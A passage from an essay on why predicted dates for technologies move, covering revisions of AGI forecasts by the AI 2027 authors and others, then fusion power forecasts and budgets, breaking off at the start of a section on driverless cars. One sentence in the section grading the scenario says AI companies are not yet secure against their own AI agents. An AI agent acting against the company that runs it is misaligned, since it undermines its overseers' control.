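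A failure would be only weak evidence against Anthropic's view, but a success would be strong evidence for it. On those probabilities, failure is about 1.9 times as likely (94/50) if Greenblatt is right as if Anthropic is, and success is more than eight times as likely (50/6) if Anthropic is right as if Greenblatt is.

Greenblatt worked backwards from powerful AI arriving in March 2027 to what people should see before then, so that he would not have to wait until July 2027. To do this, he compressed the timeline in *AI 2027* to 60% of its length.

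| Date | How much faster research engineers work | Engineering work AI can usually do alone |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | not given | virtually all research engineering |

He suggests halving METR's 50% time horizon to estimate how AI does on real engineering inside a company. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a horizon of about a working week, which halves to two and a half days. This is longer than the March checkpoint but well short of the June one, so on this measure AI was roughly five months behind schedule. OpenAI's results on its own researchers' tasks imply a horizon of only about two hours in October, short of even the March checkpoint.

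The evidence on speed is harder to interpret. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview would be ahead of schedule, but the lower figures from METR's survey are more believable. METR's November report on Anthropic is about the pace of AI progress, not how fast engineers work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreeing that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

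In early December 2026 the forecast was still unresolved. It looks likely to fail, because the schedule requires AI to do virtually all research engineering this month, and nothing public suggests that it can. Greenblatt, however, was too cautious. He expected AI by early 2027 to succeed more often than not at tasks that take a full working day, and by his own conversion from METR's data it passed that level months early. Nobody has tested whether Todd's rule for six-month claims also works for longer ones. If it does, Anthropic's 22 months would become 22 to 66, and powerful AI would arrive between early 2027 and the autumn of 2030.

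### Why benchmark forecasts don't settle the date of AGI

People who underestimated AI on benchmarks did not necessarily set their AGI dates too late, because a date for AGI also depends on how much work remains once AI has mastered the benchmarks.

Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster expected AI to master a set of benchmarks in 2030 and AGI to arrive two years later, in 2032. AI masters the benchmarks in 2026, four years earlier than she expected. If the remaining work takes one more year, AGI arrives in 2027, five years before her date. If it takes 15 years, AGI arrives in 2041, nine years after her date.

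Forecasters have good data for the first part of such a forecast and almost none for the second. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended the trend in computers' chess ratings and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. They could do this because chess ratings apply to both people and machines. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, point out that no such measure exists for progress towards high-level machine intelligence. Researchers have since built indexes that combine many tests, but nobody knows what score would amount to AGI.

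This may be why people's dates for specific tasks and for AGI seem so loosely connected. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers moved their dates for 32 specific tasks by an average of one year, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. They moved their date for when AI could do every task by 13 years. Most of the specific tasks were already much closer, which explains some of the difference, but 13 years was about a third of the time they had expected AI to take to do every task. ChatGPT seems to have changed the researchers' general impression of AI much more than their view of what it would do next. Similarly, the superforecasters expected slower progress on benchmarks than the experts did, yet they put AGI three years earlier.

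The amount of work left after AI passes the benchmarks probably differs by field. Todd had expected a larger gap in mathematics between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, but AI apparently solved a Millennium Prize problem in the same month that it reached 94% on FrontierMath. A computer can check whether a formal proof is correct, which gives developers a clear signal to train on. No such check exists for designing a useful experiment or running a café, and AI is still poor at both. Forecasters who expect most work to resemble mathematics will predict AGI very soon, while those who expect it to resemble running a café may still predict 2050 after AI passes every benchmark.

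## How the authors of AI 2027 revised their dates

Unlike most people who predict a date for AGI, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland publish a new one whenever they change their minds. Their records go back to 2018 and 2021, respectively. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a description of AI's next five years that turned out to be unusually accurate. He then worked at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded AI Futures Project, where Lifland, a highly ranked competitive forecaster, joined him.

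*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an intelligence explosion month by month. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, summarized the scenario in his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*: coding agents start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The post's subtitle was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

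They forecast several milestones, and the dates for these can be years apart:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what they mean by AGI.

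### Their dates for AGI, 2018 to January 2026

AI Futures Project collected both men's past medians for AGI. The drift rates below treat a bare year as the middle of that year.

| Forecaster | Period | Change in median | Drift rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2018 to November 2020 | 2070 to 2030 | about −17 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2020 to December 2022 | 2030 to 2027 | −1.4 |
| Kokotajlo | December 2022 to January 2025 | none (2027) | 0 |
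| Kokotajlo | January 2025 to January 2026 | 2027 to December 2030 | 3.5 |
| Lifland | 2021 to July 2022 | 2060 to 2050 | about −10 |
| Lifland | July 2022 to January 2024 | 2050 to 2038 | −8 |
| Lifland | January 2024 to April 2025 | 2038 to 2031 | about −6 |
| Lifland | April 2025 to January 2026 | 2031 to January 2035 | about 5 |

Kokotajlo's earliest dates are rough. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040, and AI Futures Project guesses that this meant a median of about 2070. In early 2020 he raised the 30% to 40%, which moves the estimated median to 2050. That change of ten percentage points accounts for 20 of the 40 years between his 2018 and November 2020 dates. The November 2020 date, 2030, was for a "point of no return", which may not be the same as AGI.

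Kokotajlo's median fell to 2027 around the time he joined OpenAI. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. He added that the slowdown in pre-training had probably shaped his intuitions too. In August, after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, he moved it to the end of 2029. By November he was saying "around 2030", because events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

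Lifland started with a late date partly because he thought people in AI safety were biased towards early ones. In 2022 he found that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. He moved to 2035 in mid-2024. He doesn't remember exactly why, but thinks it was at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. That December he moved to 2032 because of surprisingly high scores on a test of AI research engineering and early results from his own forecasting model. Each man's work influenced the other's date, so the two records are not independent.

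Both dates receded in 2025. Kokotajlo's predicted date for AGI was two and a half years away in January 2025 and nearly five years away in January 2026. The passing of time can't explain this change for forecasters who think AGI is getting steadily closer. Over the full records, though, both dates moved nearer by more than five years per year on average.

Lifland's five revisions between 2022 and April 2025 were all towards earlier dates. A pattern that regular suggests he was updating too slowly.

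### The first model and titotal's critique

*AI 2027* came with a quantitative forecast for a "superhuman coder", a milestone similar to AC but somewhat harder. The forecast used two methods. One extended METR's time-horizon trend until it reached the horizon a superhuman coder would need. The other estimated when AI would master a research engineering benchmark, then added time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and the real job.

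The pseudonymous blogger titotal attacked both in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. An important target was a version of the first method in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then infinitely many doublings take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T/(1 − 0.9) = 10T.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start. This is a mathematical singularity, like von Foerster's. The table shows how little the starting point matters for reaching a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours).

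| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 58 months | 34 months |
| 1 second | 103 months | 41 months |

On the accelerating curve, AI that could only do one-second tasks would reach the target just seven months after AI that could do 15-minute tasks. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumption that doublings speed up, and very little on what AI can do now. There is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, because an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. But that argument doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is.

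Lifland agreed to make several changes in response. In July 2025 he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and a METR study in which AI tools had slowed programmers down. His own forecast had never relied completely on the model, which gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder. He had said 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate.

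### The model of December 2025

The replacement, the AI Futures Model, tracks "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better software. It estimates how much effective compute full coding automation requires and simulates how quickly chips, human researchers and AI will supply it. The estimate of the requirement was originally based on METR's time horizons. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did.

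Much of that change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less *before* it could automate coding completely. Suppose AC needs six more years of progress at the present pace. If AI multiplies that pace by 2 on average, AC takes three years, but if AI multiplies it by only 1.3, AC takes 4.6 years.

The forecasters' own dates moved less than the model's because they had already moved part of the way. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2030 in November and December 2030 in January, while Lifland's stayed at about 2035. Lifland put AC a year and a half later than the new model did, and TED-AI a year and a half earlier, because the model left out AI's effects on chip design and the wider economy.

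### How the press made the delay longer

In January 2026, newspapers reported the new model as a delay to the end of the world. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described "about a three-year delay", with autonomous coding moved from 2027 to the 2030s and superintelligence expected in 2034. The Guardian ran a similar story, which Antena 3 relayed to Romanian readers in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, whose title begins "The end is coming later".

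AI Futures Project identified three mistakes in the coverage:

- Some articles implied that the authors had been confident of a 2027 date. It was their most likely year, but their medians were later.
- Several compared that old modal year with new dates of a different kind. These were either Kokotajlo's new medians or the result of running the model once with every setting at its median, which can differ a lot from the median of many runs.
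- Several presented the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, when they came from Lifland's settings.

Together these mistakes made the delay look much larger than it was. The apparent seven-year delay in superintelligence, from 2027 to 2034, came from comparing the group's most likely year with a date based on the settings of its more cautious member. Since publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by three and a half. Kokotajlo's new median for an automated coder (AC) was late 2029, not in the 2030s.

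The authors were partly responsible, since they had put the year in the title and, as they admitted, hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's timeline was similar to lead author Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but it was earlier than his median by the time they published. In November 2025 they had added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 was the mode. After the articles appeared, they changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default.

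### The dates move nearer again

The receding stopped within three months. The table gives their medians for AC, which are earlier than their medians for TED-AI.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's AC date | Lifland's AC date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Both dates moved about two years earlier in a little over seven months, a drift rate of about −3. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033 respectively.

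AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. METR had released new estimates of time horizons, and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for AC from three years to one.

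Small changes like these have large effects. Going from one hour to one working year takes 11 doublings, which is five years at the old rate and 3.7 at the new one. Lowering the target from three years to one removes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months. (Steady doubling would still give a later date than Kokotajlo's, because he expects the doublings to speed up.)

By August the authors considered time horizons a poor basis for the forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed two "huge weaknesses". The first is that nobody knows what time horizon AC requires, or whether any finite one would be enough. The second, which is very close to titotal's complaint, is that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate.

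They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. A speed-up of 1x means that AI gives no help, so their simple model assumes that the speed-up *minus one* grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a speed-up of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20x at AC. The quantity must therefore grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19/1) = 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months = 21 months.

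This gives May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Changed input | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| none | May 2028 |
| speed-up is now 1.2x | May 2029 |
| speed-up is now 4x | September 2027 |
| doubling takes 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| AC needs 32x | September 2028 |

These alternatives all come from estimates the authors discuss. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04x and 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. At Anthropic, the median among heavy users was 1.25x in one survey, and staff reported 4x seven months later, in April, which implies a doubling time of two months. The authors lengthened that to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the April survey, was ahead of the usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

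One reader asked why any speed-up should show that a company could do without its programmers. If AI makes programmers 20 times as fast but a twentieth of the work still needs a person, the work stops when the company fires them all. The full model addresses this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do all coding tasks. That may well be true, but the speed-up data can't show it.

Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on speed-ups, time horizons and AI company revenue all gave him nearly the same AC date. He had guessed the inputs without calculating what dates they would give, and the agreement made him a little more confident. It is only weak support for the date, though, because he chose all the inputs and all three methods rely on similar assumptions about how quickly AI is improving.

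Lifland is also more uncertain than Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo gives an 80% chance that AC will arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range runs from June 2027 to October 2070, because he gives more weight to mistakes in the model and to shortages of training data. When a reader pointed out that their TED-AI dates weren't converging even though Kokotajlo's was less than two and a half years away, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

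### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* is specific enough to allow another forecasting method, which is to compare the actual pace of progress with the scenario's and reschedule the remaining events to match. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to roughly 75% in July and gave a range of 70 to 90% in August.

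The scenario starts in April 2025 (2025.25) and reaches AC at the beginning of 2027, 1.75 years later. At 75% of its pace, AC arrives at

2025.25 + 1.75/0.75 = 2027.6,

or about the end of July 2027. A pace of 90% gives March 2027, 70% gives October 2027, and 60% gives early 2028. A reality that runs at a constant fraction of the predicted pace produces a later date, but one that doesn't recede. The date would keep slipping only if the pace kept falling, and between February and August the estimated pace rose.

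The overall 65% in the February grading averages very different results. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The 65% came mostly from things like benchmark scores and data centres, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in real work. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue, which was 80% of the prediction in February, had since passed it. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories raises the 65% to 75%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this a worse measure.

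AI Futures Project thought the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate, but calls the section on mid-2026 more of a miss. In the scenario, the Chinese government had by then merged the country's AI projects and prioritized getting more chips, which doesn't seem to have happened. The fictional leading company could protect itself against criminal gangs and disloyal staff, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI are not yet secure even against their own AI agents. The largest error was about how much public attention AI would get. That prediction was fair to grade, but as a reader noted, public attention doesn't speed up AI development, so the error shouldn't affect the estimated date.

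In August the authors also began basing all their forecasts on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, some of them had assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, while their documentation implied the opposite. Their dates are therefore earlier than the ones they would give for the real world, and the pauses of 2026 have made that difference important in practice. For example, if Kokotajlo thought there was a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent AC by November 2027, his real-world probability of AC by then would be 40% instead of 50%.

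### The November 2026 update

Less than three months after the August update, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates again. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November, forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and gave a 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027 between the two updates.

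The main cause was METR's report on Anthropic, from which the authors calculated that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. That speed-up also put AI's acceleration of research five months ahead of the scenario. In December 2025 they had moved the model's dates later, largely by assuming that AI would speed up research less, and METR's findings suggest that they lowered that assumption too much.

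Lifland and colleagues estimated the SAR date in several ways.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research AI can automate | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
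| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the results that match a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date partly because it includes the further acceleration that automation would cause. It is also the hardest to trust, because it discards more than 96% of the model's simulated futures, including most of what the authors had considered likely in August. If the model failed because its structure is wrong, the remaining simulations could be misleading too. The authors investigated why the model failed but reached no strong conclusion. The date is later if the simulations must also match a 1.2x speed-up in May.

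The reported speed-ups are no more reliable. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive. In August's simple model, a 12x speed-up would leave only 0.8 of a doubling before AC, which would then arrive around March 2027. Few people would accept that date on the basis of a poll. But according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with private data and found that the public version understated the acceleration. Forecasters outside the company couldn't have known this in August.

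The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should be earlier but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 a little below 50%. He complains that many people needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If he is right, much of November's revision was a late correction rather than a response to news. Naam thinks the forecasters are moving in the wrong direction, because the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete reliably has grown far more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted.

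In a statement quoted by Mother Jones, Kokotajlo said he now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all". From December 2022 to January 2025, he forecast AGI for that same year. He then delayed that date by about three and a half years before returning to 2027. His forecast will be easy to check at the end of 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down, as he and his co-authors are urging them to do.

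## Fusion power, long forecast as thirty years away

Kokotajlo's date moved later, then earlier again, within two years. Fusion power is the usual example of a technology whose predicted date only moves later, because it has supposedly been thirty years away since research began. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. The easiest mixture to fuse is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, heated to around 100 million degrees. Most experiments hold the hot gas, or plasma, in a magnetic field, usually inside a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak.

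### Forecasts since 1955

The first famous date came from the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. TIME's *The Atomic Future* (1955) reports that he predicted fusion would be producing useful electricity by 1975 and insisted that this was conservative. TIME's *Monster Conference* (1958) reports that he gave the same date three years later, while the American physicist Edward Teller guessed that success wouldn't come before the end of the century. Bhabha's forecast was wrong, even though its drift rate was zero. Teller's guess was right, but it didn't include a date by which fusion power would arrive.

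Bhabha's speech was vaguer than the press reports of it. Gateway House, an Indian think tank, quotes him as saying that "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" within two decades. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, considers the forecast true in some sense, because by 1975 tokamaks were confining plasma at over ten million degrees and producing neutrons, a product of fusion. If the forecast was about electricity rather than a laboratory result, it is at least fifty years late.

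In 1976 American planners were aiming for a demonstration fusion power plant in 1998. A forecast made in 1955 had given a date of 1975, so the predicted date had moved 23 years in 21 years, a drift rate of 1.1, though the two forecasts came from different people.

Turchi, who has worked in the field for 60 years, remembers the predicted wait getting longer. In *Fusion power's future* (Turchi, 2022), he says that the reactor was forecast to be ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, 20 years away when they were 20, and 30 years away when they were 30. This is the equal-wait rule again, with a drift rate of 2. The 1976 plan fits the rule quite well, since research was then about 25 years old, but Bhabha's forecast doesn't.

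### A count of 45 texts

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy*, tested the claim that fusion is always thirty years away on 45 texts from 1986 to 2022. They searched academic databases for phrases such as "years away" and recorded the number of years each text gave, using the midpoint of any range. They separated forecasts of the first plant to supply fusion power to the grid from forecasts of the first commercial plant. Their main figures, which match their results for the first plant to supply the grid, imply the following dates.

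| Year | Years away | Implied date | Drift rate since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 | |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 | 1.9 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 | 0.95 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 | 0 |

On these figures, the predicted date for fusion power receded quickly in the 1990s, by almost a year per year in the 2000s, and then stopped receding. Over the full thirty years it receded by an average of 0.95 years per year. The joke that fusion is always thirty years away was therefore nearly right about how fast the date receded, although forecasts usually put fusion less than thirty years away.

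The figures are less reliable than they look because they are points on a curve that Takeda and colleagues fitted to the forecasts, not averages for each decade. Only one of those forecasts is from before 2000, a 1989 remark that fusion was 10 or 20 years away, so the rate of 1.9 depends almost entirely on it. If straight lines are fitted instead, the distance shrinks by 0.25 years per year for the first plant on the grid and 0.43 for the first commercial one, which gives drift rates of 0.75 and 0.57. Neither slope is statistically significant, so the data can't rule out a constant distance.

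At least 12 of the 45 entries are also just versions of the joke. Takeda and colleagues assumed that anyone who quotes it more or less agrees with it. The number in the joke was 25 or 30 years in 1986, 50 in every version between 1996 and 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018. The title of Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away* uses 10. Part of the apparent optimism about commercial plants therefore comes from people telling the joke with a smaller number.

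The method also suits some real forecasts poorly. In 1989 an American committee wrote that large-scale commercial use of fusion would come in 2015 at the earliest and probably in 2030 or later. Takeda and colleagues recorded this as 25 to 40 years, with a midpoint in 2021, which is earlier than the committee thought likely.

The predicted date may have stopped moving because new forecasters joined the sample. Europe's public programme didn't bring its date forward between 2012, when its roadmap expected fusion electricity by 2050, and 2019, when a description of the programme put its demonstration plant in the 2050s. But by 2021 the sample included private companies with dates in the 2030s, which made the average date earlier even if nobody had changed their mind. Takeda himself is chief strategist at a fusion start-up.

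### Dates that depended on a budget

The best defence of the early forecasters is that governments never funded their proposals. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set out five levels of effort, called Logics, and gave each a date for a demonstration reactor. Costs are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 until the reactor starts.

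| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Total cost | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: research at an arbitrary level | possibly never | not given | not given |
| II: moderate expansion | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $580 million |
| III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $740 million |
| IV: accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $920 million |
| V: maximum effective effort | about 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1,550 million |

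From Logic II to Logic IV, a faster programme costs slightly less overall, because laboratories cost money to run every year, whether or not anyone is building a reactor. In Logic III, operations take $9 billion of the $15.5 billion total. These running costs also explain how a programme could go on forever without producing a power plant, since a small budget can keep the laboratories open but leaves too little for the large machines that have to come next.

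The next table compares two of the planned budgets with what the United States spent on magnetic fusion, in millions of 1978 dollars. The spending figures are rounded estimates.

| Year | Logic II | Logic III | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 330 |
| 1984 | 413 | 650 | 300 |
| 1997 | 582 | 703 | 100 |

Spending started near the Logic II level but didn't grow as planned, and by 1997 it was about a seventh of the Logic III budget. In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant around the end of the century, but it never provided the money. The Office of Energy Research (1985) described fusion as a "future energy option" and fitted its plan to national research priorities.

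The 1976 planners said that a reactor could run in 1998 if the country spent about $15 billion. The country didn't spend it, so their forecast didn't fail, but it wasn't shown to be right either. Bhabha's forecast had no such condition, so it can't be defended in the same way. A reader who remembers "1998" and forgets the budget will also count the planners' later dates as slips, when they may only reflect the lower funding.

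### What money doesn't explain

One problem was that plasma lost heat faster than researchers had hoped. The energy W stored in a plasma equals the heating power P multiplied by the confinement time τ, which measures how long the heat stays in. In the early 1980s experimenters found that stronger heating made confinement worse, with τ falling roughly as 1/√P. Since

W = Pτ ∝ P × 1/√P = √P,

doubling the stored energy took about four times the heating power instead of twice. In 1982 a German tokamak found a way of running that roughly doubled the confinement time, but researchers still needed much larger machines than they had expected.

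The 1976 planners had allowed for such bad news. If tokamak physics turned out worse than expected, Logic III's date moved from 1998 to 2005, the same delay that dropping to Logic II would cause. If the physics was poor, they gave no date and proposed a reassessment. Their schedule was too optimistic even for a machine already under way. They expected the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton to start in mid-1981 and to be the first tokamak to burn deuterium and tritium. It produced its first plasma in December 1982 and first used a full-strength mixture of the two fuels in 1993.

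American budgets also can't explain why no other country built a power plant. The planners estimated that the United States accounted for only about a third of the world's fusion effort, and Europe and Japan later built large tokamaks. Europe's JET set a record in 1997 by producing 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 24 megawatts of heating. So fusion research made great progress while the forecast date for a power plant kept moving later.

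ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, has had far more money than any earlier fusion experiment. In 2006 its members planned to produce a first plasma in 2016. By 2016 they had moved that date to 2025, and in 2024 the project moved the start of research to 2034. The date slipped 18 years in 18 years, a drift rate of 1, although the 2034 date is for a more complete machine. In early 2023, *Amid renewed interest in nuclear fusion, Japan's research reaches critical stage* (2023) reported that technical problems might delay construction by years. The project still hoped then to begin its main fusion tests in 2035, but the 2024 schedule moved them to 2039. Faulty welding surfaces and cracked cooling pipes were among the causes of the delay, and more money in the 1980s would not have prevented them.

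ITER won't generate electricity either. According to TecnoAndroid's *Fusione nucleare, Helion venderà energia a Microsoft già nel 2028* (2026), Europe's fusion researchers don't expect commercial plants based on ITER before the 2060s.

### Energy gain is not electricity for sale

In December 2022, lasers at the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.05 megajoules to a capsule of fuel, which released 3.15 megajoules, a gain of 1.5. The field had sought a net gain for decades. Shankland wrote in August 2026, in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, that the facility was still the only machine to have produced net fusion energy.

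That gain leaves out the electricity used to run the lasers, about 300 megajoules. A power plant that turned 40% of the fusion heat into electricity would have recovered only 1.3 megajoules. To recover all 300, the shot would have needed to release 750 megajoules of heat, nearly 240 times as much as it did.

Much of this gap comes from the facility's old lasers, which its designers didn't choose for efficiency. With lasers that turned 10% of their electricity into light, the fuel would have needed to release only 51 megajoules, about 16 times the 2022 result. In 2025 the facility reached 8.6 megajoules, which would cut that factor to six.

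A commercial plant would also have to fire several times a second for years and sell its power at a price people would pay. In 1955 American officials stressed that a pound of heavy hydrogen cost $140, against $11,000 for a pound of uranium fuel. But cheap fuel doesn't help much if the reactor is very expensive. Companies surveyed by the Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, say their main long-term difficulties are materials that survive neutrons, power efficiency and making enough tritium (World Nuclear News, *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*, 2026). Tritium is scarce and decays by half every twelve years, so a plant must make its own from lithium.

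The standard fusion must meet to be commercially viable can also rise while the technology improves. In 1979 the GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, expected the decision on whether to develop fusion for widespread use to depend on what other energy sources were available when it was made. Solar power has since become far cheaper, so a fusion plant that could have competed in 1998 might not be able to today.

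### What private companies now promise

In the trade body's 2026 survey of 56 companies, 71% expected a fusion plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) compares this with 2021, when over two-thirds expected it in that decade. The forecast has therefore hardly moved in five years, though a slip of several years within the decade could go unnoticed. The companies surveyed have also changed, and those that give up stop answering.

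These dates depend on money too. In the 2025 survey, companies said they needed another $77 billion in total to bring their first pilot plants online, about eight times what investors had committed (World Nuclear News, *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*). They had raised $14.2 billion by July 2026. The industry can meet its date even if some companies fail, so the shortfall matters less than it did for a single national programme.

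Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the largest of them, is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. In *The 'Power Move'* (2026), a promotional article from the Los Angeles Times, its marketing chief says that fusion isn't thirty years away but "actually two years away". He means that SPARC, an experiment that won't generate electricity, will start in 2027. The company's first power plant, ARC, is due in the early 2030s.

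In 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems expected SPARC to produce net energy in 2025. By February 2026 its chief executive was giving 2027, according to Zawya's *Fusion could anchor future clean energy mix, says CFS CEO*, a drift rate of about 0.5. SPARC was roughly 70% complete in January and 80% in late July. At that rate it would be finished around September 2027, leaving about four months to test it and reach net energy that year. POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* (2026) reports that when asked in July about the completion date, the chief executive said there were no updates. The company still promises grid power in the early 2030s (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). Like Kurzweil, it has kept its final date despite a delay in an earlier step.

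Helion has the most to lose if its date slips, because it contracted in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. It had expected its prototype, Polaris, to demonstrate net electricity in 2024. In February 2026 it announced that Polaris had fused deuterium and tritium and reached 150 million degrees, according to OKDIARIO's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa*. Neither result shows that the machine can produce more electricity than it uses.

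*Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported in September that the company was hedging on its timeline. A week later, *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026) also described Helion's target of supplying Microsoft with power by 2028 as uncertain. *Helion receives $175 million for semiconductors and another $50 million in investment* (UA.News) says that the company still aims to meet that target from Orion, a plant it is building in Washington state.

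The Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), updated in January 2026, disputes that recent breakthroughs could bring commercial fusion within 10 to 20 years. Even if Helion's Orion plant produces some electricity in 2028, the paper could still be right, because a first plant might sell power at a loss. To meet the commercial milestone, Helion or a rival would have to show that a second plant was worth building.

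## Driverless cars, forecast for 2020

Fusion power hasn't reached the grid, but driverless cars now carry passengers in some American cities. They arrived later than most companies had promised, and they operate as taxis in selected areas rather than as cars that anyone can buy and send anywhere.

Forecasts of self-driving cars are older than AI research. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists a forecast for 1960 from a 1940 book and a forecast for 1976 that General Motors made in 1956. The predicted date moved 16 years later in the 16 years between them, a drift rate of 1. By 2016, the heads of car and technology companies mostly expected self-driving cars within three to five years.

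### What companies promised

| Forecaster | Year | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
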